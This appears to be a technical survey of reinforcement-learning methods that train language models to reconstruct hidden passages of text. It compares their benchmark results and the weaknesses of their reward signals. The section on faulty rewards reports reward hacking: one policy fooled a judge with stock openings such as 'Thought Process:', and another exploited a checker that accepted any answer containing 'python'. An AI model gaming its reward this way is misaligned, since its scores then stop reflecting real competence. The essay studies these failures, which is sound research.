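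For the mathematical tasks, Li and colleagues added selected question–answer pairs from a dataset made for annealing, the last stage of pretraining, in which developers train on their best material. When the hidden sentence is a step in a worked solution, the task differs little from an RLVR problem. The near-tie between sentence prediction and RLVR in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about what models can learn from general text, such as ordinary web pages.

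The revised version provides a better test. Li and colleagues collected a billion tokens from encyclopaedias, web pages, scientific writing, forums and question-and-answer sites, which gave 23 million sentences. They removed sentences shorter than 16 tokens or longer than 256, and those with too much preceding text, which left 9 million. RLPT used about 524,000 of these, with eight rollouts for each. For comparison, other copies of the cold-started models received continued pretraining on the whole billion tokens. The averages over eight tests were:

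| Model | Cold start | Then continued pretraining | Then RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 40.03 | 38.45 | 42.59 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.70 | 56.89 | 61.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.41 | 31.32 | 35.92 |

The abstract reports that RLPT gained 4.6% over continued pretraining on the 8-billion-parameter model. About 1.8 points of that difference arose because continued pretraining made the model worse. Compared with the cold start, RLPT improved each of the three models by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

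This smaller gain held up well after Li and colleagues trained all the models with RLVR on a standard set of mathematics problems. The RLPT models still scored 2.2 to 2.4 points higher than the cold-start models. The other models had limited opportunity to catch up, because RLVR made only two passes through the problems and three of the eight tests are not about mathematics. Even so, three models from two families improved by similar amounts on mostly general text. This is better evidence than the preprint's mathematics results for the weak conclusion that reconstruction is a useful extra stage.

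Li and colleagues also compared RLPT with the two next-token methods on the smallest Qwen model. RLPT averaged 42.59, RPT 38.99 and RLP 37.55. The comparison with RLP is unfair because RLP started from the base model, while RLPT started from a cold-started model that already averaged 40.03. Li and colleagues reran RPT from the same cold-started model, and its average fell by about a point. This result is evidence against RPT on general web text, though it comes from a competing group and a single small model.

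### Choosing the missing steps from a list

Running a judge model beside the policy takes extra compute, and the judge can be wrong. In Golden Goose, Lu and colleagues avoid both problems by turning the hidden passage into a multiple-choice question. GPT-5 picks out several consecutive steps of important reasoning in a source text, replaces them with a marker, and writes at least ten false alternatives of similar style and length. The policy is then given the text with the gap and must choose the missing passage from a shuffled list. A program checks whether it chose the right letter. In one chemistry task, the hidden step is the reaction of ammonia with water, and one false option replaces the hydroxide ion in the equation with an oxide ion.

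They also tried an open-ended version, in which the policy wrote the missing steps itself and a judge model compared them with the original. They tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already been through long RLVR training. Every attempt failed on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks, mainly because the policy ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning, as its earlier training had taught it to do. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about this policy's habits than about open-ended reconstruction. Li and colleagues, who started from models without such habits, got open-ended prediction to work.

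When multiple-choice questions had only three options, the policy could often find faults in the wrong ones without working out what was missing. With nine options, finding those faults took more text than the answer length limit allowed, and over 70% of the mathematics tasks then produced a mix of successes and failures.

Lu and colleagues made over 700,000 reasoning tasks from three existing collections. One consists of about 600,000 questions and answers, many of them proofs, from an online forum for competition mathematics. Another has 650,000 questions and answers extracted from nearly 12,000 university textbooks. The third contains programming problems written by one language model and solved by another, with no tests. These collections already paired questions with worked answers, although the title of *Golden Goose* refers to "unverifiable internet text". Golden Goose adds a useful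 way to use answers that RLVR cannot check, such as proofs and long explanations, but this is much narrower than a method that works on any document.

### Reviving a saturated model

The main experiment concerns a model that had stopped improving. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 333 steps on a collection of 136,000 ordinary RLVR tasks called the ProRL data. They then continued in two ways, either with the same collection or with the Golden Goose tasks added:

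| Tests | After 333 steps | 156 more steps, ProRL data only | 270 more steps, new tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (6 tests) | 71.65 | 70.36 | 73.83 |
| Programming (6 tests) | 53.46 | 53.89 | 55.70 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 64.39 | 62.87 | 66.79 |
| Following instructions | 76.11 | 76.24 | 76.39 |
| Logic puzzles | 80.10 | 81.06 | 81.28 |

Lu and colleagues summarize this as a gain of 2.27 points with the new tasks and a loss of 0.79 without them. These figures average the changes in the first three rows, so the one science test counts as much as all six mathematics tests combined. Weighting all 15 tests equally gives a gain of 2.0 and a loss of 0.4. The two runs also differ in length, so the comparison is not at equal compute. This probably matters little, since the run on the old tasks was already getting worse at mathematics and science.

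This model had largely stopped learning from the ProRL collection, so almost any supply of fresh, suitable problems might have helped. To show that reconstruction is a good source of them, an experiment would have to compare it with the same number of new tasks from elsewhere. Lu and colleagues came close to this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, comparing Golden Goose with RLVE, a collection of hand-built puzzle generators, for an equivalent amount of compute. RLVE was highly effective in mathematics but raised the science score by only 0.62 points, while Golden Goose raised it by 3.48. Golden Goose also added 2.71 points in mathematics and 2.12 in programming. Since most of the tests do not use multiple choice, the model had evidently learned more than how to pick from a list. The science result is more interesting for the proposal because nobody has found a good way to generate problems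 in medicine or economics by program.

### Cybersecurity tasks from web pages

Lu and colleagues also made about 180,000 tasks from web pages on cybersecurity, a field for which they knew of no public RLVR data. These tasks are the part of their work that comes closest to using ordinary text. Because the pages were noisy, GPT-5 first extracted or summarized a passage of roughly 100 to 600 words, then built the question from it. The text that the policy had to restore could therefore be GPT-5's summary rather than the page's own wording. Many of the gaps were too easy to fill from context, and the researchers dropped every task that the policy solved in all 16 attempts.

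After 100 steps on these tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 78.99 on three cybersecurity benchmarks, up from 74.55. Over three quarters of the improvement came from a multiple-choice test on threat intelligence, where the score rose from 63.44 to 73.79. The other two scores rose by 2.27 and 0.70 points. All three benchmarks are exams, so the scores don't show whether the model got better at finding or repairing a flaw in a real system.

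Lu and colleagues call the result a new state of the art and contrast it with Llama-Primus-Instruct, an earlier model that had further pretraining and post-training on cybersecurity. They say that model gained only 1.44 points over its starting point, but their own table shows a gain of 0.99. The 1.44 figure is for a related model, Llama-Primus-Merged. More importantly, the two lines of work began from different models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored well above both Primus models before any training on cybersecurity tasks, so it already held the record. A fairer comparison would have included the same Qwen model after continued pretraining on the same pages.

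### Putting paragraphs back in place

Writing convincing false options takes a strong model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, found a task that needs none, because every option is a genuine part of the document. A program removes $K$ paragraphs from a long text, leaves a numbered placeholder at each gap and lists the removed paragraphs in shuffled order. The policy has to match each paragraph to its gap. If the policy fills $m$ of the $K$ gaps correctly, the reward is

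$$r = \begin{cases} m/K & \text{if the answer uses every option exactly once} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a perfect answer earns 1. Suppose the correct order is B, A, D, C. The answer B, A, C, D has two paragraphs in the right place and earns 0.5. The answer B, B, D, C has three gaps right but earns nothing, because it uses B twice and leaves out A.

A policy that orders $K$ paragraphs at random will place one correctly on average, so its expected reward is $1/K$, or 0.5 with two paragraphs and 0.125 with eight. It would get the complete order of eight paragraphs right only once in 40,320 attempts on average. Partial credit therefore lets the policy learn from long tasks that it can't yet solve completely. When Xiao and colleagues rewarded only perfect answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about as well as with partial credit, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did much worse.

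The training set for the two models, Llama and Qwen, contained 14,000 documents: the 8,000 longest books in an existing collection, the 3,000 longest scientific papers and the 3,000 longest code files. The average task was 49,000 tokens long. Training began with two missing paragraphs per task and progressed to eight. The aim was to improve the models' use of information spread across a very long text. The main test was RULER, a set of artificial exercises such as tracking a variable's value or finding the most frequent words. Llama's average RULER score rose from 58.76 to 67.12, and Qwen's rose from 68.86 to 72.20. The abstract reports a gain of nearly 10 points, which Qwen reached in a further experiment with 30,000 tasks.

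Gains were only moderate on LongBench v2, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about real documents. Xiao and colleagues compared their reconstruction method with earlier work that had fine-tuned the same models on 46,000 questions and answers written by a stronger model. Reconstruction scored 33.8 to the fine-tuned model's 33.2 with Qwen, and 30.4 to 31.2 with Llama. On RULER's questions about documents, it was 3.8 points ahead with Qwen and 3.5 behind with Llama. Overall, the program-made tasks did roughly as well as the larger set, which needed a stronger model to write it.

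Qwen's results depended on the training setup. It gained only 1 point on RULER when training mixed short and long tasks from the outset, and it lost 3 to 4 points when it trained on 5,000 documents with a fixed number of gaps, whatever the number. Training on the collection's shortest documents did not help it either. Llama, which started lower, improved in all these experiments. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may overfit to a single task pattern. They also list the need for long, well-structured documents among the method's limitations.

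### Writing questions from documents

The designs so far keep the document in front of the policy and hide a part of it. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Webscale-RL*, use the document only as a source of questions. Their method, developed mainly at the software company Salesforce, has four stages:

1. Simple rules and then GPT-4.1 discard documents that contain little information or make no sense on their own.
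2. GPT-4.1-mini assigns each remaining document to a field, such as health care or commerce. The pipeline also assigns up to three personas, or kinds of reader who might take an interest in it.
3. GPT-4.1 writes questions from the viewpoint of each persona, with a short answer such as a number, a name or a date. It sees sample questions from the same field.
4. GPT-4.1-mini checks that the document supports the answer and that the question does not give it away.

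With a home baker as the persona, the baking paragraph might yield the question "If a cup of flour can weigh from 120 to 150 grams, by how much can the weight of four cups vary?", with the answer "120 grams". The question must include the figures for one cup because the policy never sees the paragraph. If the question also stated the answer, the final check should reject it.

Short answers make scoring easier than in RLPT, though Cen and colleagues still use a judge model to decide whether the policy's answer matches. They also change what the policy can learn. The policy can solve the question about flour by reasoning from the figures in it, but a question that asks for a date gives the policy little to reason from. Questions like this mainly reward recall, and they give a signal only when the policy already gets the answer right some of the time.

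Cen and colleagues ran this pipeline on about a million documents from web pages, Wikipedia, mathematical texts and code, and obtained 1.2 million questions in more than nine fields. Everyday subjects, which RLVR collections mostly lack, do appear: lifestyle topics make up more than 8.6% and commerce more than 3.3%. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 150,000 of the questions, after a short warm-up on 10,000 worked answers by GPT-4.1. The baselines received continued pretraining on the million documents, in some cases after another method had cleaned them, followed by the same 10,000 worked answers:

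| Model | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench | MATH500 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.8 | 41.2 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Continued pretraining | 39.9 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| Continued pretraining, best cleaned data | 39.9 | 46.0 | 44.4 | 48.7 |
| Webscale-RL | 43.7 | 48.3 | 58.0 | 52.1 |

Much of Webscale-RL's average lead of 3.4 points over the best baseline comes from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, on which it was 13.6 points ahead. Without that test, the average lead would be 1.6 points. There was almost no gain in programming, which Cen and colleagues attribute to the small share of code in their sources. The gains of about four points on MMLU-Pro and two on BIG-Bench, which both cover many subjects, are better evidence that varied text was useful. Cen and colleagues also claim that RL needed up to 100 times fewer tokens than continued pretraining, counting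 only the tokens in the source documents, not those the policy generated.

These results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The baselines were trained on raw or cleaned documents, while the RL model was trained on questions that GPT-4.1 selected and wrote. Some of the RL model's lead may come from the questions, and supervised fine-tuning on the same questions might give some of the same improvement.

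### Dependence on other models

The table compares these four designs with the two next-token methods. Who builds the tasks matters as much as what the policy has to predict.

| Design | What is hidden | Who builds the tasks | Who scores the answers | Text in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | The next token | A small model picks uncertain positions | A program, by exact match | Competition problems with solutions |
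| RLP | The next token | A program picks positions at random | The policy's own probabilities | Web text, papers, textbooks and reasoning problems |
| RLPT | A sentence | A program splits the text | A judge model | Filtered web text; question–answer pairs added for mathematics in the preprint |
| Golden Goose | Several steps of reasoning | GPT-5 | A program compares letters | Question–answer collections; web pages on cybersecurity |
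| Document reconstruction | The positions of 2 to 8 paragraphs | A program | A program compares positions | Long books, papers and code |
| Webscale-RL | The whole document, which the policy never sees | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | A judge model | Web pages, Wikipedia, mathematics and code |

Golden Goose and Webscale-RL rely for much of the work on commercial models that are far stronger than the 3- and 4-billion-parameter policies they train. This makes their gains hard to interpret. GPT-5 picks the important steps and writes the mistakes that the policy learns to reject, so the policy may be learning partly from GPT-5 as well as from the document. Lu and colleagues found GPT-5's tasks for the three reasoning collections good enough to use without further processing. Training therefore depends on GPT-5's false options actually being false, since a policy that chose a second valid option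 would be penalized for good reasoning.

Cen and colleagues argue that their method relies less on a strong model because the document already contains the answer, so the question writer does not have to solve anything. This is a fair point about the answers, but the writer must still recognize which facts are worth asking about and include enough context to make the question solvable. GPT-4.1 also supplied the worked reasoning for the warm-up.

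A laboratory training its most capable model has no stronger model to build and judge the tasks, so it would have to use programs, older models or the policy itself. Document reconstruction shows that a program can be enough to build tasks, though only for skill with long texts. To compare judges, Li and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model for 128 steps with each of three. The average rose from the cold start's 40.03 to 41.69 with gpt-oss-120b, their usual judge and by far the largest of the three. It rose to 41.49 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is slightly smaller than the policy, and to 41.08 with a judge of the policy's own size. A judge no stronger than the policy can therefore provide most of the early gain. But these runs were only a quarter as long as the main one, and a policy may need more time to learn which wrong answers a weak judge will accept.

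## When a match with the original text is a poor measure of reasoning

A judge that never made a mistake would still measure only agreement with the original text. The proposal needs that agreement to be a sign of good reasoning, and the two can come apart in four ways:

1. The policy saw the document in pretraining and recalls the missing part.
2. The style of the document or the words near the gap give the answer away.
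3. Several continuations fit equally well, but only the original earns a reward.
4. The original is wrong, so a policy that reasons correctly disagrees with it.

A policy can earn reward without reasoning when it has memorized the original text or when the continuation is easy to guess. Where several continuations fit, a policy that reasons soundly often earns nothing because it chooses a different one from the original. An error in the original text both rewards poor reasoning and penalizes sound reasoning, since a policy that repeats the error scores higher than one that avoids it.

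### A derivation and a memoir

How much a match shows depends on the text. Here is a passage from a physics derivation:

> A block slides from rest down a frictionless slope 1.8 metres high and then along a level floor, where the coefficient of friction is 0.3. The energy it gains on the slope, $mgh$, equals the work friction does in stopping it, $\mu mgd$. **[hidden sentence]** A heavier block would stop at the same place.

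The hidden sentence is "The mass and $g$ cancel, so the block travels $d = h/\mu = 6$ metres along the floor." The last sentence of the passage hints that the mass cancels, but the wording doesn't reveal the distance. A policy may have memorized the formula from textbooks, but it still has to apply it to these numbers unless it has also memorized this page. A developer could test for that by changing the height to 2.4 metres, which makes the correct answer 8 metres. A policy that had memorized the page would still answer 6.

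A match here is therefore good evidence of reasoning. A mismatch is weaker evidence of poor reasoning, because the policy might have calculated the block's speed at the foot of the slope instead, which is also a sensible next step. If the original text had misprinted the distance as 0.6 metres, every policy that divided correctly would score 0.

The second passage comes from a memoir:

> My father sold the boat the winter I turned eleven. He told us at supper, and my brother got up and left the table. **[hidden sentence]** In the spring I found the oars behind the shed.

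The hidden sentence is "My mother asked him to pass the salt." A policy can't infer this from the visible text, and "Nobody mentioned the boat again" would fit just as well. A policy that matches the original has either recalled a well-known book or made a lucky guess. If the author had written "Nobody spoke", the policy could have matched it by choosing the most conventional reaction, and training would have strengthened that habit. The author may also have misremembered the year of the sale, but a policy couldn't tell from the passage.

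### Drawing out memorized text

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at reciting its training data. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) used this effect to find out which documents a model had trained on. They gave the model roughly the first half of a document, had it write the rest, and rewarded it for overlap with the real ending. They expected documents from the training data to be easier to reconstruct than new ones.

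The reward measures how closely an attempt matches the original's wording, regardless of meaning. It combines three measures: the share of the original's distinct tokens that appear in the attempt, the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, and the share of the original's phrases of three or more words that the attempt reproduces. The researchers compared each attempt with the real ending and seven endings from other documents, and used the best match as the reward. They weakened the supervision in this way so that the model would rely on what it already remembered. They called the method ADRA. A variant, ADRA+, gives the real ending more weight when the model's own probabilities suggest that it has seen the document before.

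The results below are AUROC scores. An AUROC score is the chance that a method ranks a random training document above a random new one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Text and model | Best method based on the model's probabilities | Sampling without RL | ADRA | ADRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book excerpts, Llama 2 7B | 63.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 78.4 |
| Wikipedia articles, Qwen2 7B | 50.6 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 60.6 |
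| Scientific papers, Olmo 3 7B | 71.1 | 81.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Competition problems, Tulu 2 7B | 78.3 | 72.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 |

Yin and colleagues had fine-tuned the last of these models on some of the competition problems. In another test, ADRA reached 98.4% on DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces that a model had just learned.

Detection improved, but the models still could not recite whole documents. ADRA+ raised the average share of reproduced phrases from 2.4% to 5.0% for the scientific papers and lowered it from 7.6% to 6.0% for Wikipedia. The gains were larger for text seen late in training, such as the DeepSeek-R1 traces, where the share rose from 22.3% to 47.7%. Some of these gains may come from sampling, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 after RL and 1.0 without it, and a lower temperature favors a model's most likely words.

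This experiment shows that RL on reconstruction can draw out memorized text, even when the reward is based on meaning. On the competition problems, an untrained model scored 74.8%, a model rewarded by a judge scored 78.8%, and one rewarded for overlapping words scored 81.3%.

The experiment does not show that a policy would recite when asked to reason. For the pretraining documents, the prompts asked only for the continuation, in two of three cases "as closely to verbatim as possible", and the model had no reason to write a chain of thought. The low overlap also suggests that a policy can seldom recite an average pretraining document. But a judge that accepts paraphrases would reward a policy for remembering the gist of a document, which is probably easier than reciting it.

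Some models recall well-known problems in detail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a test that gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems from memory, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Most reconstruction experiments have used Qwen models as policies, and some have used MATH-500 to measure gains.

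Passages that only some rollouts recall are harmful because GRPO makes those rollouts more likely, including whatever the policy wrote in its chain of thought to help it recall the passage. A passage that every rollout recalls does little harm, since it gives no training signal. Using only documents published after the policy's pretraining would largely prevent recall, but would leave a much smaller corpus.

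### What a judge can correct

RLPT's judge compares meanings, so it can accept "The block comes to rest six metres along the floor", which differs from the derivation only in wording. It would still reject "Nobody mentioned the boat again", which has a different meaning. To accept that sentence, a judge would have to decide how well it suits the memoir. The score would then be an opinion about quality, much like the preference-based rewards that are open to reward hacking. Golden Goose's list of options avoids rival continuations only if the false options are actually false.

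Judges also accept answers they should reject. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge model on MATH-500 had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They recognized 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. A policy can learn to exploit a lenient judge. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, stock openings could fool the judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

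A judge can't correct an error in the original text, because its task is to compare the prediction with that text. The most harmful errors are those the policy already tends to make. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used a model's own wrong answers as reference answers. The average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked. Popular misconceptions probably have a similar effect, since the policy learned them from the same kind of text that now supplies the reference answers.

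### Rewarding the probability of the original text

A judge is unnecessary if the reward is the probability that the policy gives to the original text after its reasoning. RLP does this for single tokens. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, extended the idea to whole answers with a method called JEPO. They treat the chain of thought $c$ as a hidden variable, something that helps to produce the text but does not appear in it. If $x$ is the visible text and $a^*$ the original answer, then

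$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}_c$ is an average over the chains of thought it might write. The left side is the quantity to increase, but nobody can add up every possible chain, and a few samples give a biased estimate of its gradient. The right side is a lower bound that sampling can estimate without bias. Suppose the policy writes one of two chains with equal chance, and the original answer has a probability of 0.5 after one and 0.005 after the other. The logarithm of the average probability is −1.38, while the average of the logarithms is −3.00. Averaging the probabilities of $n$ sampled chains before taking the logarithm makes the bound tighter, and Tang, Wang and colleagues mostly used $n = 4$.

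With one chain, the gradient of the bound has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \;+\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\big]$$

The first part is reinforcement learning, which makes a chain more likely when it raises the probability of the original answer. The second is ordinary next-token training on that answer, with the chain placed before it. This second part lets the policy memorize the answer even when the chain is poor. For short answers, Tang, Wang and colleagues found that the second part worked best at a low weight, and they suggest that memorization may be the reason.

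On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well without a symbolic checker as RL did with one. For proofs, the JEPO paper compares the method with supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. At both sizes, models trained with JEPO gave unseen proofs a higher probability than the fine-tuned models did after the same number of passes through the data. The paper reports no other measure for proofs, and it does not test whether the models became better at proving anything.

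Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with smaller models and shorter training. The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B on proofs. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the text, so lower is better:

| Training | Perplexity | Tokens in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
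| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |
| RL, log-probability as reward | 3.04 | 9 |
| RL, JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| RL, plain probability as reward | 3.62 | 470 |

The policies trained with log-probabilities almost stopped reasoning and predicted the proofs just as well as the fine-tuned model did. Interventions that preserved the reasoning either made the predictions worse or only matched fine-tuning. The policy trained with plain probabilities learned nothing, because the probability of a whole proof is close to zero whatever the chain of thought. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the earlier JEPO runs were about ten times longer, so reasoning might have improved the predictions with more training.

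These results bear on guessable gaps because most tokens in a long passage are easy to guess and only a few depend on the argument. Reasoning can help predict those few, but a clumsy chain of thought can make all the others less likely. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer chains tended to go with lower probabilities for the correct answer. RLP's reward covers only one token at a time, which may be why its policies kept reasoning.

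Probability rewards give partial credit for making the original text likely, even if the policy doesn't reproduce it. But they still favor one wording and one continuation. A chain of thought that leads to a different continuation, such as "Nobody mentioned the boat again", probably makes the original sentence about the salt less likely and so earns a lower reward. A memorized passage has a high probability whether or not the reasoning is good, and training makes any error in the original more probable.

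### Conditional Expectation Reward

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, aim at correct answers in other words. Their reward, CER, uses the policy itself to measure how closely its answer $a$ agrees with the reference $a^*$. For a question $q$, the policy writes several solutions $s_1, \dots, s_M$, and the reward is

$$R(a, a^*) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j, q)\; \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s_j, q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j, q)}$$

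This is the average probability of the reference, weighted toward solutions that would also produce $a$. So an answer gets credit when the reasoning that leads to it also tends to lead to the reference.

Take the distance in the derivation, with "6 m" as the reference. Suppose one solution correctly divides the height by the friction coefficient and another multiplies them:

| Solution | Probability of "six metres" | Probability of "0.54 metres" | Probability of "6 m" |
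|---|---|---|---|
| Divides | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Multiplies | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The reward for "six metres" is $(0.50 \times 0.40 + 0.01 \times 0.01)/0.51 = 0.39$, and the reward for "0.54 metres" is 0.02. An exact-match rule would give both answers 0.

The same mechanism can reward mistakes. One example from Xiao, Xu and Cao asks how many multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, received a reward of 0.752, and the wrong answer 13 received 0.313. They describe the partial reward as credit for being numerically close, but miscounting by one is still an error.

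They trained two Qwen3 base models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and compared several rewards. These are the averages over six tests, four in mathematics and two covering many subjects:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Probability of the reference | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Handwritten rules | 47.6 | 51.7 |
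| Judge model | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 |

CER beat the judge by 1.0 and 0.5 points without needing a second model. Exact matching alone achieved most of the improvement on these questions. When the training questions were mathematical, exact matching fell six to seven points behind handwritten rules, while CER roughly matched them.

The answers in these experiments were short, and CER is unlikely to work as well on hidden passages. Xiao, Xu and Cao prove that the expected reward equals the probability that the policy produces the reference exactly. CER can share credit among different wordings, but its average reward is therefore no larger than under exact matching. For the 20-word sentence about flour, the average reward could be about one in a million. CER also doesn't correct for errors in the reference or for memorized answers, and it gives little credit to a valid continuation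 that comes from a different line of thought.

### When a noisy reward still teaches

Defenders of the proposal can reply that a reward need not be right every time. If good reasoning matches the original more often than poor reasoning does, it earns more on average, and over many tasks the errors should cancel out. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) states the condition for rewards that are either 0 or 1:

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{incorrect}) > 0$$

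The difference in average reward between correct and incorrect answers is $J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{incorrect})$. Under GRPO, only this difference affects learning. The policy improves when $J$ is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect checker, drifts when $J$ is zero, and gets worse when $J$ is negative. For reconstruction, "correct" has to mean "well reasoned". If good reasoning matches a hidden sentence 3% of the time and poor reasoning 1% of the time, $J$ is 0.02, and the policy can still learn even though 97% of its good attempts receive no reward.

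Experiments with code support the reply. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to unit-test results. When the checker rejected 5% of correct programs and accepted 5% of wrong ones, the policy's score peaked at 0.892. When it rejected 50% of correct programs and still accepted 5% of wrong ones, the peak was 0.896. With both rates at 50%, which makes $J$ zero, the peak was 0.781. These are mostly single runs, but they suggest that a policy can tolerate a checker that rejects many good answers.

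However, those errors were random, whereas a reward for matching the original favors recall and conventional phrasing, both of which a policy can learn. Suppose guessing matches the original 5% of the time, reasoning 30% and recall 90%. Reasoning beats guessing, so $J$ appears well above zero. But if the policy reasons in 60% of its rollouts, recalls in 20% and guesses in 20%, the average reward is 0.37. Reasoning earns only 0.30, so training makes it less likely. The condition therefore has to hold when reasoning is compared with every shortcut the policy can find, as well as with poor reasoning.

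Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy came to rely on this shortcut, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because the policy gained too little from it. Conventional phrasing may be a similarly weak shortcut, since it matches only some texts.

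*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for a checker's errors by adjusting the rewards or the updates according to how often the checker is wrong. This requires error rates that depend only on whether the answer is correct. Reconstruction doesn't meet that requirement, because good reasoning seldom fails to match the original text for the derivation but almost always fails to match it for the memoir.

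Higher benchmark scores don't prove that $J$ was positive either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse. RLPT's gain of 2.5 points with a Llama model is therefore better evidence of a useful reward than its similar gains with Qwen.

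A developer could have the policy fill each gap with and without a chain of thought, and keep only the gaps where reasoning produces more matches. This would discard the memoir and any page the policy can recite from memory. It would not remove errors that the policy reaches through its own faulty reasoning. The policy would also need some training first, because RPT's starting model predicted far worse when it reasoned than when it answered directly.

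## How many useful tasks a corpus holds, and the limit on human text

The proposal depends on how many tasks remain after a developer discards the gaps where reasoning doesn't help. Its third premise is that tasks the policy can still learn from are far more plentiful than checked mathematics and code. Three counts are easy to confuse: the number of positions where a developer could hide text, the number of distinct tasks among them, and the number of tasks that are effective for a particular policy.

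### Positions and distinct tasks

Positions in a corpus where text can be hidden to make a task are very easy to find. Li and colleagues kept 9 million sentences from a billion tokens, or about one for every 110 tokens. Hiding single tokens gives about a hundred times as many positions, and hiding several passages at once gives even more. For example, there are about 55 trillion ways to remove eight paragraphs from a book with 200.

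For training purposes, two tasks are distinct if a policy that has mastered one can still learn something from the other. No program can count distinct tasks by that definition, but there must be far fewer of them than there are positions. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents before training, but a thousand differently worded pages may still give the same explanation of why bakers should weigh flour.

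Puzzle generators have the same weakness. Lu and colleagues observe that their puzzles often require reasoning similar to that in problems people had already written. A web corpus probably contains many more kinds of argument than a few hundred generators do, and this variety is a better reason for optimism than the number of sentences.

### When a task gives a training signal

Suppose a policy solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $G$ rollouts in a group succeed with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. In every other case the group is mixed, so

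$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts and $p = 0.5$, the chances of eight successes and of eight failures are each 1 in 256, so the group is mixed about 99% of the time. At $p = 0.01$, all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.99^8 = 0.923$, so the group is mixed about 8% of the time. The group is mixed equally often at $p = 0.99$, because the formula is symmetric in success and failure.

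| Chance of success | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

Larger groups make some very hard and very easy tasks useful. At $p = 0.01$, a group of 64 contains both successes and failures about six times as often as a group of eight, but requires eight times as many rollouts. The number of effective tasks in a corpus therefore depends on the text, the policy, and how many rollouts the developer is willing to run.

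The average reward doesn't determine this number either. RLPT's policies succeeded in at most about one attempt in five. If every task had a success rate of 0.2, 83% of groups of eight attempts would be mixed. If the policy always solved a fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest, the average would be the same, but no group would be mixed.

### Effective tasks in Golden Goose

Lu and colleagues counted how many tasks were effective for ProRL-1.5B-v2, meaning that the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at them. This 1.5-billion-parameter model had already trained for over 20,000 GPU hours on the 136,000 RLVR tasks of the ProRL collection, and only about 25% of those tasks, or 34,000, were still effective. About 70% of the 0.7 million Golden Goose tasks, which turn hidden passages into multiple-choice questions, were effective. These added over 450,000 effective tasks, 13 times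 the number left in the ProRL collection.

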